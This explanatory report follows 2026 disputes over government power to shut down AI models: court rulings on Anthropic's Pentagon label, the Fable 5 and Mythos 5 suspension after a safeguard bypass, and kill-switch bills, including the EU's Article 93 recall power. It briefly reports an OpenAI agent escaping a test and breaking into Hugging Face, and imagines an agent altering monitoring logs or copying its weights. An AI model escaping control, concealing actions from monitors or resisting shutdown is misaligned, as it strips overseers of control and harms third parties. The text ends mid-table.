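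The California case concerned a 2010 law on the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the law referred to covert acts, not to a position stated openly in contract negotiations. The Pentagon had also failed to explain why it could not stop buying Claude. Lin pointed out that many suppliers of military software could try to hide something harmful in an update, and that Anthropic differed from them only in having asked questions and publicly defended its terms.

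Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She cited several signs that officials did not believe Anthropic was a saboteur. The day after the designation, Michael had written to the company that they were "very close" to a deal. Federal agencies had later worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model. The government also did not defend Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with the company.

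In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued that Lin's decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a better reason to choose another supplier than to call Anthropic a saboteur, and Lin had left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with the company.

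The D.C. Circuit heard the other case on 19 May. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the judges that a government unhappy with a model could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 25 September the court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, applied a broader law from 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Katsas held that the law requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

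Katsas also addressed the lack of a kill switch, arguing that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon can't rely on models that "remain trapped in amber". A static copy protects the Pentagon from a sudden shutdown, but it will become outdated, and a military that wants the best models will keep needing new ones from the same few companies.

This reasoning is a problem because it applies to almost every AI developer. They all decide how to train their next model, and most train it to refuse some requests. Under the majority's reading, a supplier that openly declines to remove a restriction could receive the same label as one that secretly plants malicious code. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" should mean intentional, deceptive subversion, because it appears near "sabotage" in the law. She warned that whoever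 replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the designation.

The two rulings can both stand because the laws define the risk differently. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The military and its contractors therefore remain barred from using Claude on Pentagon work, while Lin's decision protects Anthropic from Trump's government-wide ban. The government was expected to appeal her ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

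On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expected it to agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The case matters to other AI companies that sell to the Pentagon, since most of them also decide what their next model will refuse to do.

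## The 18-day worldwide suspension of two Claude models, June 2026

Anthropic had no way to switch off the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's systems, but it could withdraw the models it hosted itself. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered it to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours Anthropic had withdrawn both for everyone, including Americans. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time a government's intervention led to the suspension of general access to a model. Italy's intervention had led to a similar suspension of ChatGPT in 2023, but only within Italy, so the 2026 suspension was new in its worldwide reach.

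### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending important software. Customers could also buy Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. It cost twice as much as the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

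Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and the White House heard about it. Officials spent hours on the phone with Anthropic and reportedly asked it to pull the model voluntarily, but it declined. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required a licence "until further notice" before any foreign national could use either model and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

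| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **9 to 12 June** | Customers worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners |
| **12 to 26 June** | No customers | No customers |
| **26 to 30 June** | No customers | More than 100 approved US companies and federal agencies |
| **From 1 July** | Customers worldwide, with stricter safeguards | Approved partners, with talks continuing about wider access |

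On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then the restrictions had lasted 18 days. Some accounts say 19 because customers got Fable 5 back a day later.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also offered government testers earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

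Users got a more restricted model back. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique, and it did so more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocked more harmless coding requests, which Anthropic passed to Opus 4.8. Subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, initially until 7 July, and would then have to pay extra to use it. Some people complained of a bait and switch, but the extra charge was unrelated to the order. Anthropic had planned at launch to introduce it on 23 June.

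### How an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The order covered people who were neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, wherever they were. It applied to a French engineer on a temporary visa in Boston but not to an American in Paris, so Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. It also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

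Asking users to declare their nationality would not have been enough. If ten million foreign nationals used a model and a check wrongly let through one in a thousand, ten thousand people would still have access without a licence, and the company would face criminal penalties. Business accounts are harder to check because the account key identifies the customer's company rather than the individual user. A bank in New York would have had to sort its staff by nationality before Anthropic could safely reconnect it.

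It is less clear whether Anthropic could have restored some Americans' access during the following two weeks. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) observed in passing that shutting down access might also serve a political purpose. But Anthropic probably had no other safe way to comply on the first evening.

Lutnick's second letter avoided the problem by approving organisations instead of individuals. It let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to the entities on an attached list "and their foreign national employees", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use Mythos 5 again. A provider can enforce a list of approved customers with the account keys it already has. Such a list would suit a specialised tool like Mythos 5 better than a product for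 the general public.

The letter was addressed to Anthropic, but companies that resold Fable 5 lost it as well. GitHub (2026) suspended the model throughout its Copilot coding assistant on 12 June and told customers that Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 were unaffected. Buying Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud did not protect customers from the suspension, and they regained access somewhat later than users of Anthropic's own products, where the model returned on 1 July.

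The best evidence of how completely the shutdown worked comes from public software projects. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 through Anthropic's coding tool, which can record the model's name in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). The share of their pull requests that named Fable 5 was 82.3 percent while the model was available and 0.9 percent during the suspension. Some of the pull requests in that 0.9 percent may have contained code written before the suspension.

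### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian technology that could have military uses. It normally does this with published rules, but it can also privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. A letter covering every foreign person in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

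Lutnick's letter relied on a 2018 law that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also relied on a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia. That regulation is an odd basis for a ban that also covered Canadians and Britons, and the letter didn't identify which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

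An export does not have to leave the country. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If an American company shows a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer in Texas, the law treats the design as exported to India. The dispute over Fable 5 was about whether answering someone's question counts as a release of the model. The answer depends on what Commerce was trying to control:

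| What Commerce might control | Who would lose access | How well the law fits |
|---|---|---|
| **The weights** | Foreign staff who handle the files | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
| **Particular answers** | Foreign users who ask for information needed to make or use a controlled item | Arguably, but the letter named models, not answers |
| **Any use of the hosted model** | Every foreign user | Poorly, because BIS has long treated remote use of software as outside its rules |

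Rozenshtein thought the government's overall legal framework was at least plausible, and suggested that dangerous answers could count as controlled technology. But a ban on all foreign use would then make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

BIS's earlier positions are the main difficulty for Commerce. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that BIS lacked that power. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators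 sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency already has.

Commerce could answer that hosted AI differs from ordinary software because a foreign laboratory could use distillation to obtain much of the technology without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The rules exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can recover the source code from it with much effort. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every conversation with Claude a controlled release when the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make object code one.

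Four members of the House, two from each party, put similar questions to Lutnick on 18 June in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the 2018 law requires, what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities.

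On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later, leaving little for a court to block.

The argument that ordinary use is not an export looks stronger, but a company that ignored such a letter would be taking a large risk. Adobe and Microsoft had made a similar calculation when they read sanctions broadly. A company may therefore shut down a hosted model even when the legal theory behind the letter is doubtful.

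### The argument over the danger

A senior White House official told Politico that the export controls on Anthropic were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown that Fable 5's safeguards could fail in a way that might produce a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it refused because it "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

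The concern behind this was reasonable. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards, so if Fable 5's safeguards had failed completely, the public would have had access to a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. Pausing a hosted model during an investigation leaves users without it for days or weeks, whereas a successful attack on a hospital or power grid can't be undone.

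Anthropic argued that nothing like a complete failure had happened. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company said the bypass was narrow and let users do nothing they could not already do with other public models. It said that if the government withdrew every model with a similar flaw, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new ones. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power in an essay days earlier. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, thought Amodei had brought the order on himself with years of "fear mongering".

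Later evidence mostly supports Anthropic. The company's own tests found that several less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws, though it had an obvious interest in that result. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

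The government did not publish its evidence, so it may have known something outsiders don't. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions a possible fear that a China-linked group might use the bypass to reach Mythos, but it relies on anonymous sources for this. If Anthropic's tests were right, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have done the same work with another model the same evening, and the order prevented very little harm.

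Security specialists worried that defenders had lost access to the models. On 14 June Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, and dozens of colleagues published an open letter asking the government to lift the order and to assess AI risks openly in future. They wrote that models like Mythos were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* (2026). They also warned that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. The letter had nearly 80 signatures in early reports and nearly 150 by 16 June, when Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported on it.

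The letter's two main points are in tension. If the models weren't uniquely good at finding flaws, defenders could switch to others almost as easily as attackers could, so the order did defenders little harm. Anthropic was more consistent, saying that Mythos 5 was better at this work than any other model but that the reported bypass of Fable 5 had exposed only ordinary abilities.

It is particularly hard to see why the order covered Mythos 5. The reported problem was that members of the public might get around Fable 5's safeguards, but Mythos 5 was available only to partners Anthropic had chosen. The order took a defensive tool away from foreign partners that had no need of a bypass. The government restored Mythos 5 first, to approved American users, which suggests that it soon recognised the difference between the two models.

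### A "kill switch" aimed at Europe?

French politicians who otherwise agree on little reacted similarly. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament known for challenging data transfers to the United States, called the order a clear case of a "kill switch". He said it disproved the claim that Washington would never cut off digital services to Europe. Jordan Bardella urged support for the French developer Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." In Britain, the MP Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. Few hospitals can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, but they might well depend on it by the time of a later order.

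European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the order further illustrated the need for technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers, but added that European measures should not discriminate against partners. The Commission had already proposed a package of laws on chips, cloud computing and AI earlier that month, so the suspension did not prompt the package, though it gave supporters an example to cite.

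Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argued that the order was not a kill switch aimed at Europe. Officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans. When it refused, they needed a legal power they could use that day. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from outside the United States. The Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production, and no American agency can recall an AI model the way regulators recall a medicine. Export controls were available immediately, and they work by separating foreigners from Americans. In the 1990s, they restricted exports of strong encryption while leaving Americans free to use it at home.

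Christakis therefore saw the line between foreigners and Americans as a by-product of the legal tool, not the purpose of the order. He still criticised it, because it barred a French defender protecting a hospital but did not apply to an American criminal. He also rejected the idea that Europe was better off without such models, arguing that its banks and hospitals needed them to find flaws before attackers did.

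Christakis's account of the motive is convincing, although it relies heavily on press reports of private conversations. But a European hospital that loses a model is no better off, whatever Washington's motive was. Christakis accepts this, saying that Europe's dependence is real and that countries well beyond Europe share it.

He also stressed that Americans had lost the models just as Europeans had. That stopped being true of Mythos 5 on 26 June, when approved American organisations began to get it back but organisations in allied countries did not. On 30 June Anthropic was still talking to the government about access for its international partners. The second letter gave Americans priority, whatever the purpose of the first, so European critics have a better argument against it than against the original shutdown.

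They could also point to a US presidential memorandum, issued a week before the order, that told national security agencies to ensure no company could disable an AI system their personnel depended on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* observed that the government had made Anthropic do to American allies what the memorandum said no supplier should be able to do to the United States.

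### What users did without Fable 5

Most of the developers in Hua's study moved to an older Claude model. Opus 4.8 appeared in 74.6 percent of their pull requests during the suspension. They did not obviously slow down. They averaged 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after Fable 5 returned.

Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests accepted within a week by 1.4 percentage points, but the margin of uncertainty ran from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 4.3, so the true effect may well have been zero.

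Losing Fable 5 may still have hurt some developers. More than 90 percent of the developers' pull requests were already being accepted before its release, so a better model had little room to raise the figure. In a sample that Hua checked, 95 percent of the changes were accepted by the developers who wrote them, often within half an hour. A developer who gave up on a very hard problem in June, or took twice as long to solve it, might not show up in these numbers. The study is good evidence that programmers doing routine work had an adequate substitute, largely because Anthropic's other models remained available.

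Only 26.9 percent of the group's pull requests named Fable 5 in the first two weeks after its return. Some developers may have lost confidence in it, but the higher price, the usage cap and the stricter classifier would also have discouraged use. Spending data cited by the investor Tunguz suggest that price was a factor, since a month after launch Fable 5 accounted for about 6 percent of the text that Anthropic's models processed but 11 percent of spending on them.

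There is much less evidence that customers moved to other companies. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. It found that Anthropic's share of traffic fell from 20.7 percent in the week of the launch to 17.6 percent in the last week of June. Over the same period, the share of GLM models, made by the Chinese developer Z.ai, rose from zero to 6.7 percent. The post concluded that GLM had taken most of the share Anthropic lost.

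The figures can't support that conclusion. Z.ai released a strong new model, GLM-5.2, four days after the order, and it would have attracted users anyway. The post's own daily figures show that an older version of GLM was already handling about 63 billion tokens (small pieces of text) a day in early June, nearly 2 percent of the total. The comparison also starts from a week when many people were trying Fable 5. In the week before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic had 19.1 percent of a smaller market, and by the end of June its traffic was about a fifth higher than in that week.

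The *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) from Vercel, a similar service, has the same problem. Fable 5 was catching on quickly there, drawing 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8 in its first four days. The open-weight share of traffic nearly tripled between April and June, but most of the increase came from DeepSeek's continued growth rather than from a sudden move after 12 June. GLM-5.2's daily traffic grew about fiftyfold in its first two weeks, which is easier when the initial traffic is small. Anthropic's share of spending was 61 percent in June, down from 65 percent in May but about the same as in April.

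There seem to be no published figures for outages, lost contracts or extra sales of open-weight hosting linked to the suspension. FutureSearch estimated the effect on Anthropic's value using a financial model, not observed losses. In a bad scenario, it valued the company at about $627 billion during the ban and about $720 billion after the ban was lifted, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. The research firm Forrester thought direct losses were limited because businesses had had only three days to build Fable 5 into their work.

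The suspension could have been far more disruptive if it had come six months after the launch, so its mild effects are a poor guide to the next one. Customers could also still use Anthropic's second-best model, on the same account and with much the same tools. If the order had covered every Claude model, they would have had to move to another company overnight.

The loss of trust may matter more, though nobody has measured it well. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, reported that many more American businesses were talking about open-weight models, and that Europeans especially now saw a need for fallback options. Such talk is weak evidence of switching, since a company that mentioned open models in July may still be using Claude.

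### Who held the switch

The Commerce Department could not itself shut down any copy of Claude. Anthropic could, and it carried out the order the same evening despite publicly disagreeing with it. In practice, the government could therefore switch off the models by compelling Anthropic to do it, although it was uncertain whether the law allowed such an order.

The government also kept that power after using it. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". When he lifted the remaining restrictions, he said Commerce could reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) noted that this possibility would remain a concern for the company's plans to sell shares to the public.

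The suspension gave other developers a reason to comply with government requests. On 26 June, at officials' request, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't "optimal". Kahn described the result as a licensing regime that the government denied having, with officials apparently making up the rules as they went along.

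The shutdown was an extremely fast safety measure. Samsung needed months to recover most of its dangerous phones, and Microsoft failed to take back WizardLM-2 even though it deleted the files within hours. If Fable 5 had been helping attackers, stopping it in one evening could have prevented serious harm. The suspension also gave Anthropic time to build a better classifier and let government researchers test it.

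But that classifier also suggests that a complete shutdown was more than the problem needed, because Anthropic used it to deal with the bypass by blocking a narrow set of requests and left the rest of the model available. An order to restrict only cybersecurity work until the fix was ready would have let people keep using Fable 5 to write reports or analyse spreadsheets. Sacks says officials offered Anthropic the chance to fix the problem first, so the company may share some of the blame. However, the reported deadline was ninety minutes, which left Anthropic little time to propose a partial restriction.

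The order worked completely because all the weights were on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the same letter three days later would have shut down Anthropic's own service but left every downloaded copy running.

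## Laws that would let governments order a shutdown, July to December 2026

The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with an export-control letter because no American law let officials directly order an AI model shut down. Rozenshtein argued within days that the government had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Over the next six months, members of Congress and Anthropic proposed laws to fill this gap, and a European shutdown power took effect. These measures differ mainly in what has to go wrong before a government can act and whom it can order to stop.

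### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped a security test and broken into Hugging Face. Lieu's office presented the bill in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) as a response to both that incident and the June suspension, when Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law". But the draft it released is dated 13 July, before OpenAI's disclosure, which may help explain why the bill fits neither event well.

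The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would give the shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through the head of its cybersecurity agency, CISA. It covers AI systems developed using computing worth more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. A company is covered if it runs such a system, or a product containing one, and offers it to others through a hosted service or "other similar mechanism", and if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

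Both thresholds could produce odd results. If a developer used 60 million hours of chip time to build a model, at $2 an hour the computing would be worth $120 million and the model would be covered. If the price fell to $1, the computing would be worth $60 million and the same model would no longer be covered, although it would be just as capable.

The revenue test also uses the previous year's revenue. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. If the test applies to each model separately, new models would be exempt at release. DHS could avoid this by counting a company's revenue from all its qualifying models, and the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment. It would be safer for Congress to settle this in the bill.

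DHS would have to write rules requiring covered companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving whatever depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. Lieu's office describes this as establishing a graduated response, but the text only requires DHS to consider one. DHS would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

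DHS could issue an emergency order only after determining, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it.
- Unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
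- Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts during red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or other structured testing.

Only the second kind requires any harm. If an agent ignored its instructions and deleted a customer's files, that might technically count as a loss of control, and DHS would then have to decide whether any action was proportionate. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, wrote that proposals for kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who activates them, what they shut off and when they are justified. This bill is fairly clear about who can order a shutdown, but less clear about when one is justified.

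A company that receives an order must preserve the weights and records, so a shutdown would be reversible. It must also notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. DHS then checks compliance by audit or inspection and reports to Congress.

The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If DHS doesn't decide within five days, the request is denied. A company could therefore spend a week offline before learning the outcome. It also has 60 days to ask the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit to review the order. The bill gives customers no right of appeal and sets no expiry date for orders.

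Fines can reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions. The larger fine would ruin a company that earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. OpenAI's revenue is more than $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day, so the maximum fine would cost it less than a fifth of its revenue. DHS can also ask the Attorney General to sue, and even OpenAI would find it hard to ignore a court order.

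In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control the House.

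A separate Senate bill, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require companies to build an emergency off switch for superintelligent models. On 16 September Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to approve it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, did so, as Touchberry (2026) reported in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*. Paul warned that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. A single objection is little evidence of how the whole Senate would vote.

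### The June order under the Act

The Kill Switch Act probably would not have authorised the June order. Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, but there were no known deaths, damage or independent action by the model. The bill lists disobeying the developer in a "high-stakes context" as an example of loss of control, and DHS could argue that a model tricked into helping with a cyberattack is doing that. But Amazon's work probably counts as structured testing, so DHS would still need an incident from ordinary use.

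Lieu's office says the bill also covers deployed models that have "insufficient guardrails". But under the bill's text, DHS cannot act until the guardrails have failed in practice. This makes the power harder to misuse, but is a serious limitation if the first failure could be an attack on a power grid.

If criminals had used the bypass against a real target, the Act would have worked better than the export letter. DHS could have ordered Anthropic to suspend only the suspicious pattern of use, and Anthropic would not have needed to know anyone's nationality. But the Act would not stop Commerce from sending another export letter whenever there was no covered incident for DHS to act on.

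### A rogue model on its provider's servers

If an AI agent running on its provider's computers started altering the logs that engineers use to monitor it, that would be concealment. DHS could therefore act before anyone was hurt, and the provider could stop inference the same day. But the provider would have 15 days to report the incident, and DHS might not hear about it sooner.

The order would be less effective if the agent had already copied its weights to a server elsewhere, because stopping the provider's computers would not affect the copy. The bill counts a system's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control, so DHS could act before the weights were copied elsewhere, if it learned of the access in time.

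The bill has a larger gap for models still in testing. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the July incident began in an internal evaluation and involved a model OpenAI had not released. DHS might reply that an agent attacking an outside company has left the "controlled environment" that red-teaming requires, or that a company's unreleased models are covered once its released ones qualify. Both arguments are plausible, but a law meant for rogue AI should not depend on them.

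### An open-weight model run by strangers

The Act's definitions apply to whoever sells a model as a service. A cloud company that hosts someone else's open-weight model can be covered, but a company that runs the same model only for its own staff can't be, because it doesn't offer the model to a third party. The bill also exempts anyone who runs or supplies a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A developer that publishes weights without hosting them is probably not covered either, since a download is not obviously similar to a hosted service.

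In a hypothetical example, ten cloud companies together earn $2 billion a year from one open-weight model. Two earn $600 million each and eight earn $100 million each. If DHS counts revenue separately for each model, it can order only the two largest hosts to stop. If use is proportional to revenue, the order covers 60 percent of hosted use. If half of all use is on private machines, it covers only 30 percent of the total. Customers of the two large hosts can also move to one of the other eight.

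DHS must consider how companies make their weights available when it updates the definitions, so it could try to bring more open-weight developers under the Act. But no definition would enable those developers to shut down other people's copies. California's vetoed SB 1047 would likewise have limited its shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled.

Lieu seems to have been thinking mainly of hosted models. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from his office, he said the bill was urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies. The bill's definitions make sense for those models, but it offers much less protection against a dangerous open-weight model, particularly one small enough to run without a commercial host.

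### Europe's power to ask for a recall

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider refuses, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with OpenAI's revenue, 3 percent would be about $1.2 billion. The American bill's maximum fine would reach that amount after 60 days.

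The power has applied since 2 August 2026, so the Commission did not have it when Anthropic suspended its models in June. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but not this date. Models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The Commission does not seem to have used Article 93 against any model.

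The Commission can act before an incident occurs. It can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 93 requires only that this request be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make any commitments binding. Such a dialogue might have suited the dispute over Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic resolved by training a better classifier. But Article 93 has no emergency timetable, and an evaluation followed by a dialogue could easily take months.

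Recall is difficult to apply to open weights. Article 93 uses "recall" for models, although the Act defines it only for AI systems. The developer could delete its own files, end licences where their terms allow, and ask known users to delete their copies, but most copies could still keep running. The Commission would have difficulty justifying a fine for failing to do the impossible, so it would probably ask for those steps and accept an incomplete result.

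European authorities have other ways to reach copies of an open-weight model. If a company builds the model into a commercial product, national authorities can act against that product as an AI system, and can order its recall if it is dangerous. A company that modifies the model heavily enough can become the provider of a new model, to which Article 93 applies directly. Neither route helps much with someone running an unmodified copy at home.

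If Amazon hosted an open-weight model from DeepSeek, DHS might be able to order Amazon to stop under the American bill, but not DeepSeek if it had only published the weights. The European Commission could ask DeepSeek to recall the model, but Article 93 gives it no clear power over Amazon. A government would need power over the hosts to stop most hosted use of an open-weight model, and the EU would have to find that power outside Article 93.

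### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

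Under a draft bill, the Commerce Department could have an AI model halted for 45 days if it persuaded a federal judge in Washington, D.C. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reported that the bill has a revenue test of $500 million and a computing threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047.

Lieu's bill lets DHS act on its own decision, but only after an incident, while Anthropic's draft lets a court act before any harm occurs if the government proves that a catastrophe is close. Commerce probably could not have proved this in June if Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same software flaws. It could not have used export controls instead, because the draft bars every other "department, agency, or officer" from suspending a model, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft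 AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Article 93 | Anthropic's draft |
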